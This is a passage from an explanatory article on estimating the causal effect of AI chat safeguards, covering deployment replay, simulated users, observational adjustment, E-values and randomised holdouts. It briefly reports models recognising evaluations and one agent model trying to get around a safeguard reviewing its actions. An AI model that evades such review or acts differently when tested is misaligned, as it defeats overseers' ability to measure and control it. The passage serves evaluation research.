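Williams and colleagues separated these two kinds of error with one more replay. Write r(5.4) for GPT-5.4's real rate, r(5.4→5.2) for its rate when replaying prefixes from GPT-5.2's period, and r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when replaying prefixes from its own. Then

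r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares two sets of prefixes with the model and software held fixed, so it measures the shift in prefixes. The second compares replay with the real service for the same model and period, so it measures how faithfully the replay environment reproduces that service.

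The errors from the prefix shift and the replay environment can partly cancel, so a forecast can be close to the real rate even when each error is larger than the forecast's overall error. Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 12 of every 100,000 replays of old prefixes and 8 of every 100,000 replays of new ones, while the real rate is 10 per 100,000. The prefix shift multiplies the forecast by 1.5 and the replay environment multiplies it by 0.8, so the forecast is 1.2 times the real rate.

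OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the environment alone made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed.

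This violates the consistency assumption, because the GPT-5.4 in the replay was not quite the GPT-5.4 that people used. Comparing two replays removes any distortion that multiplies both rates equally, which may be why the directions were more reliable than the rates. But a faulty browser tool, for example, could distort one model's behaviour much more than another's.

Shifts in the prefixes caused smaller errors, though even these could hide the effect of a safeguard that cuts harm by 10 per cent. Very old traffic makes forecasts worse. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Still, forecasts from WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time, so people without access to a company's logs can learn something from it.

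Williams and colleagues also tracked real rates week by week. At the median, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile they varied more between deployments. A before-and-after comparison could therefore show a change as large as the typical one between models, even if no new model had launched.

They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so changing traffic is not the only possible cause of the variation. Chance probably contributed too. If the 200,000 sampled GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would turn up only once or twice a week on average. Replaying each week's prefixes with the same model and system prompt would show how much of the variation came from the traffic.

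### Four replays for one launch

Williams and colleagues changed the model and did not test their method on safeguards. Extending it to safeguards is therefore an inference, but the same logic applies to any safeguard that acts between the user's message and the reply, such as a filter, a rerouting rule or a line in the system prompt.

Take the bundled launch in which the harm rate in companionship conversations fell from 40 to 36 per 10,000. The company could draw companionship prefixes from the month before the launch and have each one answered four times. The rates of harmful replies might be:

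| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 30 |
| New model | 44 | 36 |

The 40 and the 36 match the log, which is some reassurance about the replay environment. The other two figures describe combinations that no user encountered. They show that the new model is worse than the old one and that the safeguard more than made up for the difference.

The safeguard prevents 10 harmful replies per 10,000 with the old model but only 8 with the new one. Switching to the new model adds 4 harmful replies per 10,000 without the safeguard and 6 with it. Changing the model first gives 4 − 8 = −4, and adding the safeguard first gives −10 + 6 = −4, so there is no unique way to divide the total fall of 4 between the model and the safeguard. A company deciding whether to keep the safeguard on its new model needs to know the safeguard's effect on that model, which is a reduction from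 44 to 36 harmful replies per 10,000, or 18 per cent.

If the rate after the launch had been 31 instead of 36, the company could replay prefixes from after the launch, with the new model and the safeguard on. A result of 31 would mean that the conversations had changed, while 36 would mean that the replay was missing something about the real service.

If replies are independent, the company needs roughly 100,000 prefixes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 44 and 36. It would need about 3 million to detect the fall from 5 to 4.5 in the original example's work conversations.

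Prefixes from before the launch contain no refusals by the new safeguard, so they test only a user's first encounter with it. Prefixes from after the launch contain refusals, but a conversation that the safeguard ended early has no later messages to replay, so the sample over-represents the conversations it left alone. Replaying only opening messages avoids this selection within conversations.

### What a single reply leaves out

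A replay stops after one reply, so it misses what the user does next. Suppose 100 people ask for dangerous instructions and a new filter blocks 50 of them. Half of those 50 reword the request and get an answer. Replay would show a 50 per cent reduction, although only 25 per cent of the people failed to get an answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. Those experiments concerned new models, however, and a refusal gives people a much stronger reason to change their wording than a slightly different answer does.

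Nobody can leave the service during a replay either, so the method estimates the direct effect, not the total effect. For safeguards that work only by changing what users do, such as reminders to take a break or warnings that deter people from asking, it could find no effect even if they worked well.

Replay also can't reliably measure rare harms, because too few of them appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and correcting for it afterwards, but this won't catch a new model's failures if no old prefix triggers them. Using the same grader for every cell of the table also doesn't remove the grader's mistakes.

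Replay is clearly better than traditional tests at keeping a model from recognising that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its actions depend on files, websites and other software that have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5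 per cent, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The simulation is least reliable where the new model's actions differ most from the old one's, because the original session then helps less.

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews the agent's actions, while Sol tried 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among its current methods.

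### Simulated users bring the confounding back

To get past the first reply, the company could have a language model play the user. It would write a short description, or persona, and let the simulated person talk to the service once with the safeguard and once without it. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is an observational study, even though it appears to put the same person in both conditions of an experiment.

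The reason is that a persona leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from whatever it reads next, including the treatment. Let L be the persona and X everything else about the user. A real randomised experiment would give

Σ_x P(H | S=s, X=x, L) · P(X=x | L)

but the simulation gives

Σ_x P(H | S=s, X=x, L) · P(X=x | S=s, L)

The difference is in the last factor, as it was between the adjusted and raw comparisons of the invented service. Language models learn from text in which the kind of person someone is affects what happens to them, so what happens to a simulated user is evidence about who that user is. So the back-door path S ← X → H is open again, even though the analyst assigned the safeguard.

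Suppose the persona is a 30-year-old who wants company, and the safeguard is a crisis hotline message that has no effect on anyone. Without the message, the model simulating the user plays someone in crisis 10 per cent of the time. With it, the model infers that something is wrong and does so 30 per cent of the time. If the harm rate is 220 per 10,000 for people in crisis and 20 for everyone else, the overall rate rises from 40 to 80 per 10,000, so the message appears to double the rate of harm.

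Lin and colleagues looked for this drift with negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment can't affect in reality. In one experiment, simulated users with a given age and sex discussed a book or film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it. The researchers then asked the users about fixed characteristics such as race and citizenship. If the positive and negative groups were the same people, their answers would have the same distribution apart from chance. For many of the models tested, the answers differed substantially. In the film experiment, two of the smallest and oldest models drifted very little. This fits the explanation that drift comes from skill at inferring context, in which case better models won't fix it.

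Adding detail to the persona helps, much as adjusting for more confounders would. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users in both conditions for more facts about themselves, chose among the answers at random, and added those to the persona in both conditions. Drift fell for many models but hardly changed for some, notably GPT-OSS-20B. In an opinion survey, adding general facts such as income and education initially increased drift for several models. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome worked better. The estimated effects stabilized after a few rounds, but that doesn't prove they were right, because the users in the two conditions may still differ in a characteristic nobody asked about.

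Even without drift, simulated users may not react as real ones would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which inflated the success rates of the AI agents they talked to. A simulated user who politely accepts a refusal would likewise make a filter look better than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

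Checking a simulator against old logs is difficult because the logs don't contain users' answers to replies they never received. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as giving up early or pursuing the wrong goal. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six, and their combined scores favoured simulated users told to approve broken work. Zhou and colleagues' new set caught all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others had missed. When they applied it to six simulators, none came first on all three of its levels, which measure how well a simulator ranks agents, matches users as a group and matches each individual user.

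## How closely does adjustment match randomised experiments, and how much hidden confounding would overturn a result?

Replay works for anything the company can rerun, but when an effect depends on users' choices, the company has to estimate it by adjusting for confounders in its logged data. The best test of adjustment is to try it where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. In this test, called a within-study comparison, researchers estimate the effect from the experiment, estimate it again by adjustment using people in the same setting who were not randomly assigned, and compare the two estimates.

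### One feature, two outcomes

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a feature that Microsoft released for Windows in two ways at once. In the first two weeks of December 2022, the company switched it on for a random 2.6 per cent of about 435,000 computers. On another 445,000, users could switch it on themselves, and 4.5 per cent did. These volunteers were heavier users, and Microsoft classed 69 per cent of their computers as highly engaged, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. Young and Dillon adjusted for how much people used the computer and each browser, their past engagement, region and type of user (such as gamer or developer), and the computer's manufacturer and specifications.

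The first outcome was a general measure of the computer's performance, in units that Microsoft keeps secret. Comparing volunteers with everyone else gave an effect of 1.21, about six times the experimental estimate. Young and Dillon then dropped nearly a third of the computers, mostly ones whose users were very unlikely to adopt the feature, because few volunteers resembled them. Among the remaining computers, the raw difference was 0.55, the adjusted estimate was 0.206 and the experimental estimate was 0.210. The match is partly luck, since the experiment's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.36. It also depended on careful modelling, because the adjusted estimate was no better than the raw difference when the machine-learning models were poorly tuned.

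The feature was meant to change the second outcome. In the experiment, it cut the probability of this outcome by 43 per cent. Adjustment gave a cut of 54 per cent, hardly different from the raw comparison, and none of the five methods came close to the experimental result. Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. Among volunteers, their variables predicted this outcome barely better than chance.

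The two figures could also differ without a hidden confounder if the feature works better for people who want it. Some volunteers may have been using it for months, whereas the experiment imposed it for two weeks on people who hadn't asked for it. Whatever the reason, the same computers, variables and methods gave a good estimate for one outcome and a bad one for the other. A chat company that has checked its adjustment on the length of conversations therefore can't assume that it will work for self-harm.

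### Settings that people can switch off

In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) made four comparisons between observational estimates and randomised experiments at Twitter. Three concerned personalised features (push notifications, emails and the order of posts in the timeline), and the fourth concerned a quality filter that hid notifications a model judged to be poor. In each experiment, a random control group never had the feature. Everyone else had it unless they opted out, and between 1 and 10 per cent did. For the observational estimate, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who opted out. They adjusted for up to 12 variables, including the account's age, number of posts, number of followers and privacy settings.

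The experiments showed that personalisation made people spend more time on Twitter. Every observational estimate, adjusted or not, showed the opposite. One explanation is that people who change their settings tend to be heavy users anyway. Another is that the few who opted out preferred Twitter without personalisation and used it more as a result.

The quality filter is the closest of the four to a safeguard. Milli and colleagues measured how often people blocked strangers who had mentioned them, which should happen less if the filter hides unpleasant messages. The observational estimates showed a reduction, but it was 2.5 to 5 times too large. An error of that size would make a 10 per cent reduction in harm look like one of 25 to 50 per cent. The people who opted out may already have been receiving more junk.

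A standard check did not reveal these errors. After weighting, the two groups matched closely on almost all 12 variables, but people can match on everything in the records and still differ in what they want. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because platforms offer choices when nobody can model users' preferences adequately, yet adjustment has to account for those same preferences. Their argument may be too broad, since adjustment might have worked better with better records. Most of the 12 variables were basic facts about an account, and the researchers couldn't use activity just before opting out, because people who never opted out have no opt-out date to count back from.

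### What richer records can do

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) tests whether seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes people share it too. Facebook had run an experiment that hid friends' posts for randomly chosen combinations of user and link. Eckles and Bakshy replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million cases in which the user hadn't come across a friend's post, and adjusted for different sets of variables.

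| Adjusted for | How many times as likely people were to share a link after seeing a friend's post |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All 3,719 variables, mostly past sharing from other websites | 7.4 |
| Experimental estimate | 6.8 |

Adjusting for a single variable, how often someone had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed most of the bias. But adjustment barely helped for websites that few people had shared before, because there was little past behaviour to adjust for.

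Adjustment can greatly overstate an effect even with very rich records. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments at Facebook and adjusted for more than 5,000 variables, including people's earlier responses to the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of what they would do. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median increase was 5 per cent in the experiments, but 24 and 64 per cent under the two adjustment methods. For earlier steps, such as viewing a product page, the median was 29 per cent in the experiments, but 83 and 173 per cent after adjustment.

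Gordon and colleagues think the data are more to blame than the methods. Each time somebody opens Facebook, the company runs an auction to choose which advertisements to show, based partly on predictions of how that person will respond. Facebook typically didn't keep the details of each auction, so the researchers couldn't tell why one person saw an advertisement and a similar person didn't.

### Which of these does a safeguard resemble?

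Whether adjustment succeeded depended on whether the records captured the factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For a safeguard, that depends on how it came to be switched on. An optional setting resembles the Twitter features, so a company should be very reluctant to judge it by comparing people who keep it on with people who switch it off.

A rule that sends conversations to a more careful model according to a risk score resembles Facebook's advertising system. The chat company can do better than Facebook by saving the score and everything else the rule used, as they were when the rule was applied. But if the rule reroutes every conversation above a threshold and none below it, positivity fails even with complete records, because no score occurs both with and without the safeguard.

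Past behaviour should help too, though less than it did for shared links, mainly because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide have never done so before, and new users have no history at all. The rarity of harm is a lesser obstacle, since people in Facebook's link experiment shared only about 2 to 13 links in every 10,000, much like the harm rates of the invented service. Measuring the safeguard's effect also requires more precision. Eckles and Bakshy's best estimate was almost 10 per cent too high, which was within the margin of error but as large as the whole effect of the safeguard in the original worked example.

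All four studies compared people over the same period, so none tested a before-and-after comparison, in which the two groups differ by date. In such a comparison, even detailed data on each person's history cannot show what else the company changed on launch day.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Without an experiment, a company can't measure its hidden confounding, but it can calculate how much would be needed to explain its result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the strength of a confounder with two ratios. For a safeguard that seems to reduce harm, they are:

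- a, the largest ratio by which any one value of the confounder is more common without the safeguard than with it
- b, the largest ratio between the harm rates at two values of the confounder, with the safeguard's setting held fixed

The risk ratio is the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. Ding and VanderWeele prove that

true risk ratio ≤ observed risk ratio × ab / (a + b − 1)

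A simple case shows where the last term comes from. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies harm by b when present. It distorts the comparison most if it is present in every conversation without the safeguard and in a fraction 1/a of those with it. Harm without the safeguard is then b times its basic rate, and harm with the safeguard is b/a + (1 − 1/a) = (a + b − 1)/a times the basic rate. Dividing the first by the second gives ab / (a + b − 1). The proof covers confounders with any number of values, and several confounders acting together.

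In the original worked example, the harm rate fell from 12 to 7.65 per 10,000, a risk ratio of 0.64. Companionship conversations were twice as common before the launch and had eight times the harm rate of work conversations, so a is 2 and b is 8. By the formula, a confounder this strong can distort the risk ratio by a factor of up to 16/9, or 1.78, more than enough to explain the whole fall. That is the worst case, and the change in traffic mix distorted the ratio by a factor of only 1.41 (12 divided by 8.5), because companionship conversations never came close to making up all the traffic.

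Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 to reduce the two ratios to one number. It is the smallest value that would let a confounder explain away the whole result if a and b were equal. Writing R for 1 divided by the observed risk ratio, and setting both a and b to E, gives

E² / (2E − 1) = R

and therefore

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

If the harm rate falls by 65 per cent, as OpenAI reported for two of its topics, the risk ratio is 0.35, R is 2.86 and the E-value is about 5.2. To account for the whole fall, some kind of conversation would have to be 5.2 times as common before the safeguard as after it, and 5.2 times as likely to be harmful as other conversations. For the 10 per cent fall in the worked example, the E-value is about 1.5.

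A confounder with one ratio below the E-value can still explain the result if the other ratio is far enough above it. In the worked example, the raw fall has an E-value of 2.5, but the traffic mix could explain the fall with ratios of 2 and 8.

### A second change on launch day

An E-value of 5.2 sounds reassuring, because few characteristics of users change that much in two months. But suppose that the company also released a new model on the day it launched the safeguard. The old model answered every conversation without the safeguard and none of those with it, so a is infinite. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by a gives

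ab / (a + b − 1) = b / (1 + (b − 1)/a)

As a grows, (b − 1)/a shrinks to zero and the expression approaches b, so the new model can explain away the result if b is at least R. For a 65 per cent fall, the new model needs to have cut harm by a factor of only 2.9 rather than 5.2. For the 10 per cent fall, a factor of 1.1 is enough.

This is the bundled-launch problem again, and the E-value misses it because it assumes that the confounder is only moderately associated with the safeguard. Two other changes made at the same time as the safeguard could each have a smaller effect and still account for the fall in harm between them. If their effects multiply, two changes that each cut harm by 41 per cent together cut it by 65 per cent, and two that each cut it by about 5 per cent together cut it by 10 per cent. An ordinary update to a system prompt or a detector could easily have an effect of about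 5 per cent.

The same calculation can show how much confounding would explain part of an effect. A company that measured a 65 per cent fall in harm might be disappointed to learn that its safeguard caused only a 30 per cent fall. Confounding would have to turn a risk ratio of 0.7 into 0.35, which could happen if another change on launch day halved harm.

### Are E-values worth reporting?

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, object that the E-value rises almost linearly with the estimated effect and so adds no information to it. They also argue that there can be no general rule about how small an E-value is too small. The first point is correct as arithmetic, because the E-value of 5.2 is calculated from the 65 per cent fall in harm alone, without any information about the users, the model or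 the detector.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that there is no universal threshold. They were responding to a survey by Blum and colleagues, which found that 33 of 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate and not for its confidence interval. This omission can matter a great deal. If the 10 per cent fall had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 17 per cent, the E-value for the end nearest zero would be only 1.16, and a change on launch day would need to cut harm by just 2 per cent to explain that smaller effect. VanderWeele and Mathur also want researchers to name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of the confounders they recorded. Their main defence of E-values is that the usual alternative is worse, since 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals apparently didn't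 discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

They concede that even a large E-value is weak evidence of a causal effect if several confounders are unmeasured, and that with three or four important ones the data probably can't answer the question. For a chat service, this concession matters more than the critics' objections do. A safeguard that goes live at the same time as a new model, a new detector and a new school term has three such confounders.

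A similar check was misleading in the Windows study. Young and Dillon calculated how much of the unexplained variation in both adoption and outcome a hidden confounder would have to account for to erase each effect. The figure was 1.3 per cent for the general outcome, which adjustment had estimated correctly, and about 75 per cent for the targeted outcome, which it had estimated wrongly. The correct estimate therefore looked fragile and the biased one looked robust. This happened because the first effect was tiny and the second was enormous, and a tiny effect is easy to erase whether or not it is real.

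E-values would have had the same weakness. The E-value for erasing a 54 per cent reduction is nearly 4, but the E-value for making a true reduction of 43 per cent look like 54 is only about 1.8. Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the treatment's cost. This is good advice for safeguards too, because a company usually expects its filter to have some effect and wants to know whether that effect is large enough to justify the refusals.

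### Outcomes that the safeguard shouldn't affect

A company can also look for direct signs of confounding with a negative control, which is an outcome that the safeguard can't affect but other changes would. Suppose a filter acts only on conversations about self-harm. After its launch, harmful replies about self-harm fall from 10 to 7 per 10,000 conversations, but harmful replies about fraud also fall, from 5 to 4. The filter can't have caused the second fall, so something else must have changed, such as the model, the users or the detector.

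Critics of research on how habits spread among friends have used the same idea. Eckles and Bakshy cite a 2008 study in which Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found apparent social effects on acne, headaches and height. Having tall friends doesn't make anyone taller, so a method that finds such an effect is probably detecting something else that friends have in common.

It is tempting to use the fraud figure as a correction. If the other change reduced both kinds of harm by 20 per cent, self-harm would have fallen to 8 without the filter, and the filter's own effect is the fall from 8 to 7, or 12.5 per cent. This is the ratio version of parallel trends, with topics in place of regions, and it needs the two topics to respond in the same proportion. Merely detecting a problem takes less, but it still relies on three assumptions:

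- The safeguard doesn't affect the control outcome. This fails if the self-harm filter drives away people who also ask about fraud, or if engineers built it by making the whole model more cautious.
- The control outcome responds to the same hidden changes as the main one. A new school term might affect self-harm but not fraud, so a steady fraud rate wouldn't rule it out.
- There are enough cases. With 100,000 conversations a month, the fall in fraud would be from 50 harmful replies to 40, which could easily be chance.

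The control also has to involve the people who received the treatment. Young and Dillon compared computers without the new feature in their two samples and detected no difference in either outcome. The comparison is good evidence that the samples were alike, but it couldn't have revealed a difference between volunteers and everyone else, because it left out the volunteers.

Proximal inference uses variables of this kind to correct an estimate. For example, people who intend harm tend to switch off the optional filter for conversations about dangerous substances. The company can't see intent, but it knows who has also asked about fraud, which the filter doesn't affect, and who uses an anonymising network, which we assume has no effect of its own on harm. Suppose that with the filter off, the harm rate is 26 per 10,000 on anonymising networks and 18 elsewhere, and that people who have asked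 about fraud account for 30 per cent of conversations on those networks and 20 per cent elsewhere. As in proximal difference-in-differences, the company looks for two numbers that reproduce both rates, a for people who have asked about fraud and b for everyone else. Solving 0.3a + 0.7b = 26 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 18 gives a = 82 and b = 2. If people who have asked about fraud account for 20 per cent of all conversations, with the filter on or off, then the harm rate with the filter off for everyone would be 0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 2 = 18. If the two network groups are equally large, the raw rate with the filter off is 22, which is too high because it over-represents people who intend harm. Repeating the calculation with the filter on gives the rate to compare with 18.

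The proxies must meet the same conditions as in proximal difference-in-differences, except that the filter's setting replaces the region and harm replaces the change in harm. Each value of the hidden factor must also occur both with and without the filter, so the method can't separate a safeguard's effect from that of a new model launched on the same day.

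## What could a lab randomise or record to measure one safeguard?

A company that assigns the safeguard at random needs none of these corrections. Suppose the hypothetical service draws a random number for each account and uses it to switch the safeguard on for half of the accounts. In the causal graph, this removes every existing arrow into S, including the one from calendar time, and makes the draw the only cause of S. The factor P(S | time), which described how the safeguard was normally assigned, becomes P(S=1) = 1/2.

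Every back-door path begins with an arrow into S. The only such arrow now comes from the random draw, which affects nothing else, so no back-door path is left to block. The empty set is a valid adjustment set, and

P(H | do(S=s)) = P(H | S=s)

The company can simply compare the two groups' harm rates. Positivity also holds, because every kind of conversation can occur with or without the safeguard on every date. The groups may still differ in intent or distress, but only by chance, and the margin of error accounts for that.

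Mistakes in the analysis can still bias a randomised comparison. If the company gives the safeguard to 5 per cent of accounts in October and 50 per cent in November, the graph again has an arrow from calendar time to S, so the analyst has to compare accounts within each month. Dropping people who left is also a mistake, because the safeguard may have caused them to leave. The company can validly measure harm per conversation or per account originally assigned, but these are different effects. In the earlier example of a filter that drove companionship users away, harm fell by 36 per cent per conversation and by 43 per cent per account originally assigned.

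### How many conversations does it take?

Harm is rare, so a randomised experiment has to be large. Experimenters usually choose a size that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. For harm rates p₁ without the safeguard and p₂ with it, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

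conversations. Detecting the fall from 12 to 10.8 per 10,000 in the original worked example takes about 1.24 million conversations per group.

The formula treats conversations as independent, but one account may contribute many, and people who have one harmful conversation are more likely to have another. If each account contributes m conversations and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05, it needs 1.95 times as many, or 2.4 million per group.

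Detector errors increase the number of conversations needed, even though both groups have the same detector. If the detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and raises 5 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, the true fall from 12 to 10.8 per 10,000 appears as a fall from 14.6 to 13.6 flags. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 2.4 million conversations per group, before allowing for repeat users.

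The 1.24 million conversations without the safeguard would include about 1,500 harmful ones. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction takes roughly that many harmful conversations however rare the harm is, so if the harm is a catastrophe, the experiment would need about 1,500 catastrophes. Even if the safeguard were perfect, a standard test with two equal groups would need at least six catastrophes, all in the unprotected group, to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, so the experiment would still be unacceptable.

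A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about the safeguard's effect. A billion conversations without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per billion, whether or not the safeguard contributed. For these harms, a company can measure only earlier steps, such as how often a filter stops testers from obtaining dangerous instructions. The link between those steps and a catastrophe still has to be argued rather than measured, as in the dispute over Anthropic's risk report.

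### Holdouts, random order and factorial launches

A holdout is a small, randomly chosen group that temporarily goes without a change that everyone else receives. It can be smaller than either group in an evenly split experiment because the group it is compared with is much larger. If 5 per cent of accounts go without the safeguard, the company needs about 684,000 conversations in the holdout and 13 million outside it. A service with 10 million conversations a month would collect these in about six weeks.

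Holdouts are also the easiest way to separate a safeguard's effect from that of a new model released on the same day. The company gives everyone the new model but withholds the safeguard from the holdout group. The log then includes data on the new model without the safeguard, which is missing when both are launched together for everyone.

Another option is to give every account the safeguard but randomise when each one gets it. If another randomly chosen quarter of accounts receives it each week, the company can compare them fairly with the accounts still waiting, but only for the first three weeks. Measuring what happens after people have had months to learn how to get around the filter requires a longer holdout. Randomising the order works better with accounts than with regions, because with only 20 regions, most of the troubled ones may still go first by chance.

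A factorial launch randomises the model and the safeguard separately, so accounts fall into four groups. The groups match the four combinations in the replay table, but their rates would also reflect how people react, for example by rewording a request or leaving.

The company can use all the data to estimate the safeguard's average effect over both models, because half of the accounts with each model have the safeguard. Finding out whether the safeguard works better with one model than the other takes much more data. In the replay table, the safeguard prevents 10 harms with the old model and 8 with the new one. Detecting that difference of 2 would take about 81 times as many conversations as detecting the average effect of 9. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) makes a similar point about varying many features at once, and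 adds that some combinations may make no sense to users. Ten separate safeguards would produce 1,024 combinations.

### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

Each of these designs leaves some people without a protection the company could have given them. If the safeguard lowers the rate of harmful conversations from 12 to 10.8 per 10,000, a holdout of 684,000 conversations contains about 82 harmful ones that the safeguard would have prevented. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise this objection to experiments on social media, where unmoderated posts can also hurt other people. They add that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. On a chat service, someone could open several accounts and keep whichever one had no filter.

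One argument for withholding a safeguard from a holdout group is that nobody yet knows whether it helps, and if it backfires, that group is better off. This is a good reason to test break reminders and hotline messages this way, but a poor one for a filter on instructions for making weapons, where the doubt is about how much the filter helps and a single failure could be terrible.

The company can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone has some protection. This shows only which version is better, and the difference between versions is usually smaller than the effect of having the safeguard at all. If one filter cuts harm by 10 per cent and the other by 12 per cent, telling them apart takes about 29 million conversations per group.

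Randomising only the order of a rollout is easier to defend. When a company can't launch a safeguard everywhere at once, because reviewers need training or the more careful model has limited capacity, some people have to wait anyway. Choosing the order at random doesn't make more people wait, but it is harder to defend if the company could have put the people most at risk first.

Stopping early limits the harm further. If a safeguard halves the rate from 12 to 6, the company could detect the effect after about 39,000 conversations per group and then switch the safeguard on for everyone. But checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points has about a 14 per cent chance of declaring a useless safeguard effective or harmful. Testing at the 1.6 per cent level each time brings that chance back to 5 per cent. Experiments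 that stop early also tend to overstate the effect, because a result exaggerated by chance is more likely to trigger the stop.

### Just above and just below the threshold

Many filters give each message a risk score and act when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a message that scores 0.81 is probably much like one that scores 0.79, so comparing messages just above and just below the threshold approximates a randomised experiment without withholding the filter from any message it would normally act on. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Positivity fails for the score because the filter always acts above the threshold and never below it, so the design relies instead on the assumption that, without the filter, harm would change smoothly as the score passes the threshold.

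Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used this design on a Facebook classifier that scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one and warned the people who wrote them. The data covered 412 million public English-language comments by US adults between June and August 2022. In each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, gave more weight to those closest to it, and counted what happened next. They did the same for each user.

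The threshold didn't fully determine which comments were deleted. Facebook sometimes deleted lower-scoring comments after users reported them, and other systems exempted some higher-scoring ones. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. This treats crossing the threshold as an instrumental variable, like the random reminder described earlier.

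These were the main effects of deletion. An "intervention" means that Facebook hid or deleted a later comment.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in threads with up to 20 earlier comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later interventions in those threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| First-time offenders' comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Interventions against first-time offenders in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

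Deleting a comment in a short thread also reduced interventions against the other people in the thread, so deletion seems to have affected their behaviour. After 28 days, first-time offenders were commenting about as much as they otherwise would have, but Facebook was still intervening against them less. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone.

Interventions fell in short threads partly because there were fewer comments. Based on the averages in the table, the number of interventions fell by 63 per cent, but the number per comment fell by only about 30 per cent. An intervention is also a kind of flag, so someone who learned to word threats in a way that Facebook missed would be counted as having stopped making them. In longer threads, the estimate was so imprecise that deletion might have prevented three interventions or caused more than seven.

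The results apply only near the threshold, so they don't show what deletion does to people whose comments score far above it, who may be more determined. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might work better at a different threshold, and that at the higher threshold they compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. The effect at the threshold is the right one for a company deciding whether to move its threshold slightly, but it may badly mislead a company deciding whether to keep the filter at all.

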